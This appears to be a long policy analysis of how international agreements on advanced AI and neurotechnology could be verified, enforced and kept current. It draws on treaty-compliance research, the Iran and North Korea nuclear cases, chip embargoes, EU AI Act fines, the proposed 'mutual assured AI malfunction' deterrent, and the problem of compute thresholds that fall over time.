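The US government rejects centralised international control of AI and has declined to endorse even some voluntary texts. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later, at a summit on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but neither the United States nor China did. China prefers to build institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific countries that November. Such a body could help poorer countries obtain AI, but China has not offered to let it inspect Chinese data centres.

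The UN's institutions for AI have limited power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence and publishes a yearly report, but it is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Governments scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI, which excludes the systems that rival states fear most.

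The panel could still make a deal easier by convincing both rivals that racing is dangerous. A report by scientists from both countries might persuade them better than a warning from either government. But the panel can't make companies show it their unreleased models, so its evidence may lag behind the technology.

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to move much faster and reach an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour that nobody may allow, whatever its benefits. The campaign's examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission. The signatories wanted the prohibitions to be verifiable and strongly enforced.

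By early December 2026 governments had made no such agreement. The closest is the statement on nuclear weapons that two presidents made ten months before the call. It has no verification or enforcement. The talks on autonomous weapons were the best chance of a binding red line in 2026. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that in August the UN and the ICRC said the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to one. The talks could now produce one in 2028 at the earliest.

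The last major meeting of the year is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami in mid-December. The United States is the host, and its themes include cutting regulation and promoting new technology, so it is unlikely to propose global limits on AI. The G20 also works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, could block an agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet there, and AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January. They could also publish an agreed text of the Shenzhen understanding without anyone else's consent. If it included even one sentence on which military actions count as "major", their armed forces would learn more from it than they did from the interview.

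## Penalties: whether they work and who can impose them

Suppose Trump and Xi published such a text, and one of their armies then let software approve a whole air campaign. The other government could protest, suspend talks, cut off trade in chips or stop following the rule too. These are all forms of enforcement, which means responding to a violation in a way that leaves the violator worse off or reverses the violation.

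Enforcement is only part of what gets people to follow a rule. An inspector who discovers that a mine is collecting its drivers' brain data has verified a violation but hasn't yet changed what the mine does. A regulator who then fines the mine and makes it delete the recordings is enforcing the rule. If the owner of another mine hears about the fine and cancels an order for brain-recording headbands, the fine has also deterred a violation. A regulator who shows the first mine how to plan shifts so that drivers aren't exhausted is helping it comply. Deterrence depends on what people expect, so a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, but even a harsh penalty can't deter violations that happened before anyone expected it.

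### Punishment or help

The American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes doubted that fear of punishment explains much about how states treat their agreements. In *On compliance* (1993), they argued that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, so "states usually comply" and "states cheat whenever it pays" are rival starting assumptions. They preferred the first. They also thought a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance overall, which may fall well short of perfect compliance by every member.

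They argued that most breaches have fairly innocent causes. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack money or trained officials, or the economy may change in ways it can't control. They thought other states should respond by settling what the rule means, offering technical and financial help, and making everyone's conduct easier to see. They also objected to punishment on practical grounds. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions mostly work against weak countries. Retaliation can also set off a long series of reprisals that does more damage than the original breach.

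Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high and punishment rare, but thought this showed very little. They compared it to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and hears few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras have switched to easier music. States make a similar choice with treaties, since they rarely spend years negotiating a rule they expect members to break.

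A treaty's depth is therefore what matters, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each gains from the other's cut but would gain more by keeping its own tariff high. To make cheating on a 5% cut unprofitable, the injured country has to threaten to suspend the deal for two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension can deter cheating only on cuts of up to about 37%.

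An AI race works similarly. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 3 a year, mutual racing was worth 1, and each year's payoff counted 80% as much as the previous year's. Suppose inspectors always catch a cheat. If racing alone for a year is worth 5 to the cheat, the injured state needs to threaten only two years of racing in return. If racing alone is worth 9, the injured state must threaten seven years, and if it is worth 11, the threat must be to race forever.

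Downs and colleagues have the better argument about limits on advanced AI. If the United States or China trained a model above an agreed number of operations, neither ambiguity nor a shortage of engineers would explain the violation. Ambiguity and lack of capacity don't explain every violation in less dangerous areas either. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol set a clear limit on each European member's air pollution, and Norway exceeded its 2010 limit for nitrogen oxides despite having capable officials.

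Chayes and Chayes are more convincing about rules that are vague or that governments have little reason to break. A poor country with no data protection agency may want to stop mines from reading drivers' brain data but be unable to. The draft superintelligence agreement bans some research in vague terms, so states would have to settle honest disputes about what it covers before they punished anyone.

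The case for penalties is also incomplete. Downs and colleagues showed that high compliance is weak evidence that penalties are unnecessary. They didn't show that adding penalties would get states to accept deeper treaties. Some states might refuse to join instead.

### What the statistics show

The broadest evidence comes from a review that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. In a ten-year project, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and the analysis covered 53 of them, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview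 with the co-author Mathieu Poirier.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The combined results for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

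Among treaties outside trade and finance, Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement mechanisms were associated with larger effects, but complaints, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not. This supports Downs and colleagues and counts against the hope that transparency alone will produce compliance. But the timing of treaties' effects fits better with Chayes and Chayes. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and no effect when they measured from its entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier think the negotiations themselves may persuade governments, before any legal penalty could apply. Trade and finance treaties also worked about as well without an enforcement mechanism as with one, probably because members gain from each other's trade anyway.

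These results are less decisive than the titles suggest. A treaty may have had an effect that a small number of studies failed to detect. Almost every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with members. States also choose which treaties to join, which can make penalties appear to work when they have no effect.

Comparing compliance rates across treaties can overstate the effect of penalties, because penalties can change which governments join. Suppose 60 of 100 governments already intend to limit a pollutant and the other 40 don't. If a treaty has no penalties, all 100 join and 60% comply. If it has fines, only the 60 join, and all of them comply. Someone comparing the two treaties would credit the fines with raising compliance from 60% to 100%, although no government changed how much it polluted. The comparison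 can also understate the effect of penalties if governments insist on them mainly where they expect cheating.

Researchers disagree about how large this problem is. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted International Monetary Fund rules against restricting payments mostly kept to them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the rules had mainly screened countries, attracting those that would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a rejoinder to von Stein, sensibly points out that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, and disputes her statistical method.

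The finding on enforcement also covers only certain penalties. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for the review, listed legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming". In the interview, Poirier describes an enforcement mechanism as a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's bodies as examples. So the review gives some support to writing penalties into an AI treaty, but none to bombing a country or cutting off its chip supply without an agreed procedure.

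### Iran

Iran has faced nearly every kind of penalty states use against one another. It is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and, when it didn't, imposed several rounds of sanctions.

Under a deal with six major powers in 2015, Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. The penalties since then have come quickly:

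| Date | What happened | Basis in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance | The agency's statute |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed nuclear sites | None |
| 27 September 2025 | UN sanctions returned | The "snapback" procedure of the 2015 deal |
| 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked again, beginning a longer war | None |
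| 9 September 2026 | The board reported Iran to the Security Council | The agency's statute |

The snapback mechanism in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal prevented a Security Council veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Permanent members could veto that vote, so a single participant with a veto could bring sanctions back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used snapback to restore sanctions in 2025.

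The veto mattered again when the sanctions had to be enforced. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries blocked a resolution to extend the mandate of a UN expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions, although the vote was 11 to 2 in favour. The UN had authorised the panel a year earlier but never approved its members. Russia maintains that snapback was illegal. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), it also argued that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025, leaving the Council no basis for discussing the matter. The sanctions remain in force on paper, including a freeze on Iranian assets and a ban on arms deals, but Russia and China, two of the countries best placed to trade with Iran, don't recognise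 them.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, the first referral in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Reports differ on the reason for the referral. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) connects it with an old investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) emphasises Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites and dates a finding of non-compliance over this to June 2026. The difference matters because Iran's government blames its non-compliance on the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks may partly excuse Iran's refusal to admit inspectors since June 2025, but they can't explain why it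 failed to account for traces that inspectors had found before then.

### Enforcement or breakdown?

The return of sanctions on Iran in 2025 was enforcement in the ordinary sense, because Iran had agreed to the procedure in advance. But it was tainted, because Iran could reasonably say that another party had broken the agreement first without being penalized.

The strikes on Iran are harder to classify. Iran suffered for its conduct, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Their defenders can point out that two decades of sanctions and talks had not ended Iran's nuclear programme. But no treaty or Security Council resolution authorised the strikes, and they left inspectors knowing much less about the programme.

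The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency admitted in a November 2026 report that it still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

The IAEA has also lost track of Iran's uranium. When inspectors last had a figure, Iran held 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes four Western governments telling the agency's board that it had lost continuous knowledge of the stockpile "for a year and a half".

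Under the 2015 deal, Iran could keep only 300 kg of uranium in its usual gas form, enriched to less than 4%, and inspectors could confirm this. Some of those limits were due to expire by 2030, so the deal was not a permanent solution. Still, other states worry most about whether Iran has material for a bomb and where it is, and they are worse off on both counts than when the agreement worked. The strikes look more like a consequence of the deal's breakdown than a way of enforcing it.

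They also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. Iran told the agency in November that it couldn't discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to protect its confidentiality. A government hiding a bomb project would make the same complaints, but so might one with nothing to hide if it feared, as Iraq had, that inspections would help its enemies attack.

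The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April 2026 and signed a memorandum in June, but they missed an August deadline for a full agreement and began striking each other again. Qatar has since offered an interim deal under which the United States would lift its naval blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) reported on 5 December that Iran was studying the offer and the White House had not responded. A day later, Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quoted Iran's foreign minister as saying that the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting seven demands or by taking steps that allowed talks about them. After so many penalties, inspectors will probably return only as part of a trade.

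### North Korea

North Korea also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council the next year. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site but negotiated instead. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

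The freeze held for eight years under inspection, which is a point in favour of help over punishment. But North Korea was also secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed when the United States confronted it in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea that year and tightened them repeatedly until 2017, with Russia and China voting in favour. The sanctions made the country poorer, but it kept its weapons and now probably has several dozen. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of the sanctions. The United States and ten other countries set up their own monitoring team, and France has suggested that something similar might work for Iran.

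Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty without building a bomb and suffered two bombing campaigns, while North Korea left, built one and has suffered none. Another government might conclude that a violator's safest course is to finish quickly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because North Korea could shell Seoul with artillery before it had a nuclear weapon. But that conclusion would be especially dangerous for AI, where a project might take months instead of years.

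### Cutting off chips and cloud access

People most often suggest penalizing violators of an AI agreement by denying them advanced chips. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022, but not because China had broken an AI agreement, and China can't get the restrictions lifted by accepting limits on AI. A penalty can change a government's conduct only if the government can avoid it by complying and end it by returning to compliance. The United States could sell China more chips and threaten to stop if China broke an agreement, but the additional chips would also make cheating easier.

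A chip embargo also works too slowly to stop a project already under way. A country with a million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit researchers have proposed, in about a month. During that month, the country would still have all the chips it had before the embargo. The embargo would mainly hurt its next project, since it couldn't replace worn-out chips or keep up with its rivals' purchases.

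Withdrawing cloud access is faster, because a company that rents out computing power can close a customer's account in minutes and keep the chips. But a customer who has finished training can copy the model's weights out before the account is closed, so the provider would have to notice the violation early. This penalty would also reach only countries that rent computing power abroad, so it would do little to either of the leading powers, whose most sensitive projects run on chips at home.

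### Trade measures

The United States and China can hurt each other through trade. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China answered with 125%. China also began to require export licences for several rare earths, of which it refines about 90% of the world's supply. Some car factories abroad briefly ran out of magnets. By mid-May the two governments had agreed to cut their new tariffs by 115 percentage points.

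The episode shows that trade penalties, unlike most penalties, can reach both countries. It also shows that they are hard to sustain, because each government gave up measures that were damaging its own economy. A threat to cut off trade over a secret training run would be credible only if the government making it thought the run was worse than a recession.

States also have to decide how large a penalty should be. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country may retaliate up to the value of the trade it has lost. Downs and colleagues instead require a punishment to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it. For AI, these two tests could lead to very different penalties. A secret model that gave its owner a military lead might cause no measurable loss of trade until the owner used it.

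The WTO's enforcement has weakened too. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now often keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Trade treaties may work well on average, but they also depend on powerful members being willing to accept rulings against them.

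### Fines on companies

Fines are much more routine, because a regulator can impose them under national law without accusing a foreign government. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

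For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If the developer thought it had a 30% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €360 million, and a violation expected to earn more than that would still look worthwhile. Losing the European market would be a much larger penalty. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the developer's sales, exclusion would cost it €8 billion a year in sales, but European users would also lose access to the model.

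For the most powerful models, the AI Act mainly requires developers to assess risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. It doesn't cap the size of a training run, so the Commission could use its powers under the Act to enforce an international limit only if the EU first wrote that limit into its law. The Act also exempts research on models not yet on the market and systems built purely for military or national security purposes, so a secret government project would fall outside it.

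Governments may also defend their companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital regulations he considered unfair to American firms. A large fine on an American AI developer could therefore start a trade dispute, and the European Commission would have to weigh that risk before imposing one. But American and Chinese companies that want European customers have to deal with the Commission, so its fines are among the few penalties that can reach both countries' developers without either government's consent.

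### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent that needs neither a treaty nor a court. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start with covert interference and, if that failed, openly attack data centres. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

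"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, already roughly describes the relationship between the AI powers, since none of them would let a rival take control of the world unopposed. The paper recommends that states make MAIM more stable by being clear about what would provoke an attack and by keeping data centres away from cities. Sabotage is appealing because it could stop a project before it succeeded, which a chip embargo or a fine could not.

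The threat deters a state only if the state believes that its rival would notice the project in time, be able to stop it, and dare to try. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the project would still have about a 66% chance of going ahead.

Critics have challenged all of these conditions. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in August 2025 that states may be unable to observe how close a rival is to superintelligence, because a breakthrough in algorithms would be much harder to see than a missile silo. A state could then miss a real bid for dominance or attack over a false alarm. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft superintelligence agreement, argued that MAIM needs clearer red lines, drawn well before the point of danger. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to critics that deterrence doesn't depend on perfect information.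 That is true, but deterrence based on imperfect information can also lead to wars by mistake, which are especially dangerous between nuclear powers.

MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates only after it is attacked, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a rival that has not attacked anyone, and hope the rival doesn't treat the strike as the start of a war.

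Iran is probably the closest real precedent for attacking an AI project, and it gives the idea only limited support. Attackers with excellent intelligence wrecked the known enrichment plants but lost track of 441 kg of uranium. A model's weights would be easier to move, because someone can copy them to another building before the attack. The chips are harder to replace, so an attack might delay a project without ending it. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

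MAIM alone doesn't enforce an agreement, because the rivals have agreed on nothing and each decides for itself what justifies an attack. An agreement on red lines would reduce that problem. It would also reduce the need for sabotage, because states that could inspect each other's data centres would have other ways to respond.

### Penalties that could reach the United States or China

| Penalty | Against China | Against the United States |
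|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions | China can veto them | The United States can veto them |
| Chip embargo | Yes, but less each year as China makes more of its own | Only if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands acted against their protector |
| Loss of cloud access | Only for companies that rent chips abroad | Hardly, since the largest cloud companies are American |
| Trade measures | Yes, at a high cost to whoever imposes them | Yes, at a high cost to whoever imposes them |
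| EU fines or exclusion | Companies that sell in Europe | Companies that sell in Europe |
| Sabotage or attack | Possible, with a risk of war | Possible, with a risk of war |

The penalties that a legal body could impose would barely affect the two governments, and the penalties that would affect them are expensive or dangerous. That leaves the simplest response, which is for the injured state to stop complying with the agreement too. It can do this without anyone's permission, and no veto can block it. But a government that fears a race may not carry out its threat to resume one, as in Gan's model.

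The two governments could agree on smaller penalties in advance. A late declaration might lead to extra inspections, and a blocked inspection might automatically suspend access to shared chips until the inspectors got in. The suspension would have to work like snapback, in which sanctions returned unless states agreed to stop them. The chips would also have to be somewhere the violator didn't control. A third country could host them, but it would need to be willing to cut off a superpower's access.

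### Penalties for misusing neurotechnology

Ordinary fines suit neurotechnology much better than advanced AI, because an employer who reads brain data can gain money but not control of the world. Since February 2025, for example, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

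A headband that gave a mine a daily anger score for each driver would plausibly break this rule. A fatigue score would not, because the Act's introduction expressly excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so the penalty would not apply, however heavy it was.

Regulators can also take away what a company gained. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A similar order could make a company that sells brain-recording headbands delete software trained on improperly collected recordings. It would go further than the order in Chile's Emotiv case, which covered one man's data, and would remove the reason for collecting the recordings.

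Governments that misuse neurotechnology are harder to punish, because a state that scans its citizens' brains for signs of dissent is unlikely to fine itself. Other states could ban exports to the agencies and companies involved, as the United States did in October 2019 when it blacklisted Hikvision and other Chinese firms over the surveillance of Uyghurs. Those firms lost access to American components, but the surveillance continued. An export ban on headsets would probably achieve even less, since a government can build them from ordinary electronics. A ban on implants might work better because they need specialised parts, but it should exempt replacements and repairs for patients who already have implants.

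## Staying in an agreement as politics and technology change

Other states can penalise a government only for breaking a rule that still applies to it. Suppose a country joins a treaty against reading workers' brain data, then gives a year's notice of withdrawal. If it lets its mines buy headbands that read drivers' brain data once the year is up, the drivers lose their privacy without anyone breaking the treaty.

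Continued adherence means staying in an agreement whose terms still cover what its members set out to control. It differs from compliance at a given moment, because a state can violate a treaty for years without leaving it, or keep to its limits after it has ended. An agreement can also fail without any violation if a party leaves, the text expires, or the technology changes so that the terms no longer cover it.

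### Leaving with notice

Most treaties let a party leave if it warns the others first.

| Agreement | Notice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | The state must explain which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |
| Council of Europe AI convention | A little over 3 months | None |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months | A state at war can't leave until the war ends |
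| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | Only after four years under its limits |
| UNESCO membership | 12 to 24 months | The state must still pay what it owes |

Exit clauses make governments more willing to join an agreement, and a state determined to leave will probably leave even without one. A notice period gives the other members time to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its departure. North Korea avoided this wait in 2003 by claiming it owed only one day's notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had served the rest in 1993 before suspending an earlier withdrawal.

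Three months' notice of withdrawal is very little time in AI. If an agreement limited only training runs, a departing state could also spend those months lawfully hiring researchers, writing code and buying chips, then start training the day its duties ended.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, although neither country had withdrawn. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the treaty took effect in 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend it for five more. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it in 2021, two weeks after Biden took office.

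Much of the treaty had stopped working by the time it expired. In early 2023 Putin "suspended" Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending the required data, and the United States then withheld its own. Russia remained a party to the treaty, and the US State Department considered its refusal to share data non-compliance. The department found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

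In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The Trump administration wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and wants to address China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

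Little has happened since. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

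A government that withdraws from a treaty has to make a deliberate decision and can expect criticism for it, but it can let a treaty expire just by not answering a letter about renewal. An AI agreement could avoid this by renewing automatically every two years unless a party objected. Each party would still have a regular chance to leave, but the agreement wouldn't end through neglect alone.

### The American exit from UNESCO

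The American withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). The date follows from UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), under which a member leaves on 31 December of the year after it gives notice.

The exit has little legal effect on the Recommendation on neurotechnology, which never obliged the United States to follow it. The American government still had to submit the text to its own authorities, because the deadline for doing so fell seven weeks before the exit. That deadline came a year after the conference closed on 13 November 2025, according to the Permanent Delegation of Germany to UNESCO's *Review of the 43rd UNESCO General Conference in Samarkand* (2025). From January the United States will have no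 duty to report on what it has done and no vote on any revision. California's law on neural data will still apply, and American companies that sell headsets in Europe will still have to obey any laws that European parliaments base on the Recommendation. The main loss is probably information, since many of the leading companies are American.

The reasons for leaving are more worrying for anyone who wants global goals for technology. South Asian Herald's *United States to Withdraw from UNESCO by End of 2026* reports that the US government complained that UNESCO puts too much emphasis on the Sustainable Development Goals, which the government called "a globalist, ideological agenda". Faggella took these goals as his model.

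The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and 2018, and returned in 2003 and 2023. In January 2026 Trump ordered it out of 66 international organisations. In September it gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The Council of Europe also produced the AI convention that the United States has signed but not ratified. Scher and colleagues think a halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades. Even a 20-year halt would have to last through five American presidential elections, and China would know this when deciding what to give up.

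### How quickly a state could break out

Breakout time is how long a state would need to gain a decisive advantage after abandoning an agreement. In nuclear policy it usually means the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. American officials estimated that the 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, long enough for other countries to notice and respond.

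The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed arsenals fairly quickly now that New START has ended. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that up to 800 American nuclear weapons are available for bombers, and that crews could load hundreds of them onto the planes within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to submarines would take many months, and putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. But none of this would be decisive, because Russia would still have more than enough warheads to retaliate.

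With AI, breakout might be both quick and decisive. A country that expelled the inspectors and kept a million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft superintelligence agreement allows, in about 42 minutes. A model trained with that much computation would not give it a decisive lead, since companies have already trained models with more. Nobody knows how long it would take to build a system that would give it one. As a rough comparison, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

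A short breakout time gives other states little time to investigate, argue and act. It also gives each side a reason to keep a team and a plan ready in case the other leaves the agreement, and those preparations shorten the breakout time further. In a crisis, both sides might then race to leave first.

An agreement can lengthen breakout time by limiting what a state holds in reserve. New START allowed each side only 100 launchers beyond the 700 it could deploy, so that neither could expand quickly. An AI agreement could cap each country's total stock of chips, or require owners to store idle chips separately from the networking equipment that makes them useful for training. Separate storage would work best if some of the equipment were in another country, because a government can seize anything in its own territory.

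### A fixed limit on a moving target

Suppose states ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations because they consider the models trained at that level today too dangerous. If the compute needed for the same capability keeps halving every eight months, the rate that Epoch AI estimated, it falls almost threefold a year. After *t* months, a limit that still covered the same capability would be

10²⁵ × 2^(−t/8)

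| Years after signing | Limit needed (operations) | H100s that could reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²³ | 140 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 50 |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10²² | 18 |

The limit would have to drop to 10²³, a hundredth of its original level, after almost four and a half years. At the fast end of Epoch AI's range, it would have to drop that far in less than three years, and at the slow end in nearly eight. The estimate stops at 2023, before developers made large gains by training models to reason through problems, so the current rate may well be faster.

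By the fifth year, 18 chips would be enough, barely more than the 16 that the draft superintelligence agreement would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. The limit would therefore have to fall too, and inspectors would struggle to find sites that small. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement gets more expensive because more people become able to break the rule. They think that if the limit kept falling, even secret chip factories would eventually become feasible, since a violator could use a smaller, simpler plant.

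A lower limit would also cover university laboratories and small companies that nobody had in mind when the states signed. So a compute limit can work for several years, perhaps longer if a ban on some research slows improvement in algorithms, but probably not for decades.

### Changing the rules after signing

Formal amendment is the slowest way to update a treaty, because many governments usually each have to accept the new text. In 1995 UNESCO's members voted to make every withdrawal take effect exactly 24 months after notice. Two-thirds of the members had to accept the change, and UNESCO recorded in 2022 that it still had not entered into force. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed for a given AI capability would have halved about 40 times in those 27 years.

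The ozone treaty has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for tightening the limits on chemicals it already controls. If the members can't reach a consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed members binds everyone. No parliament has to ratify the change. The original 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which applies only to the states that ratify it.

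States can also put details in a technical annex with its own procedure for changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists its most closely controlled chemicals this way. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the list, and the change took effect in June 2020. Twenty-seven months from the attack to the change taking effect is quick for a treaty with more than 190 members, but the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about tenfold in that time.

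| Method | Who has to agree | Problem for a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Many governments, each separately | Far too slow |
| Adjustment | A large majority, which binds the rest | The US or China might not accept being outvoted |
| Technical annex | Usually everyone, or a large majority after an objection | One or two years may be too long |
| Council of the US and China | Both | Either can block a change |

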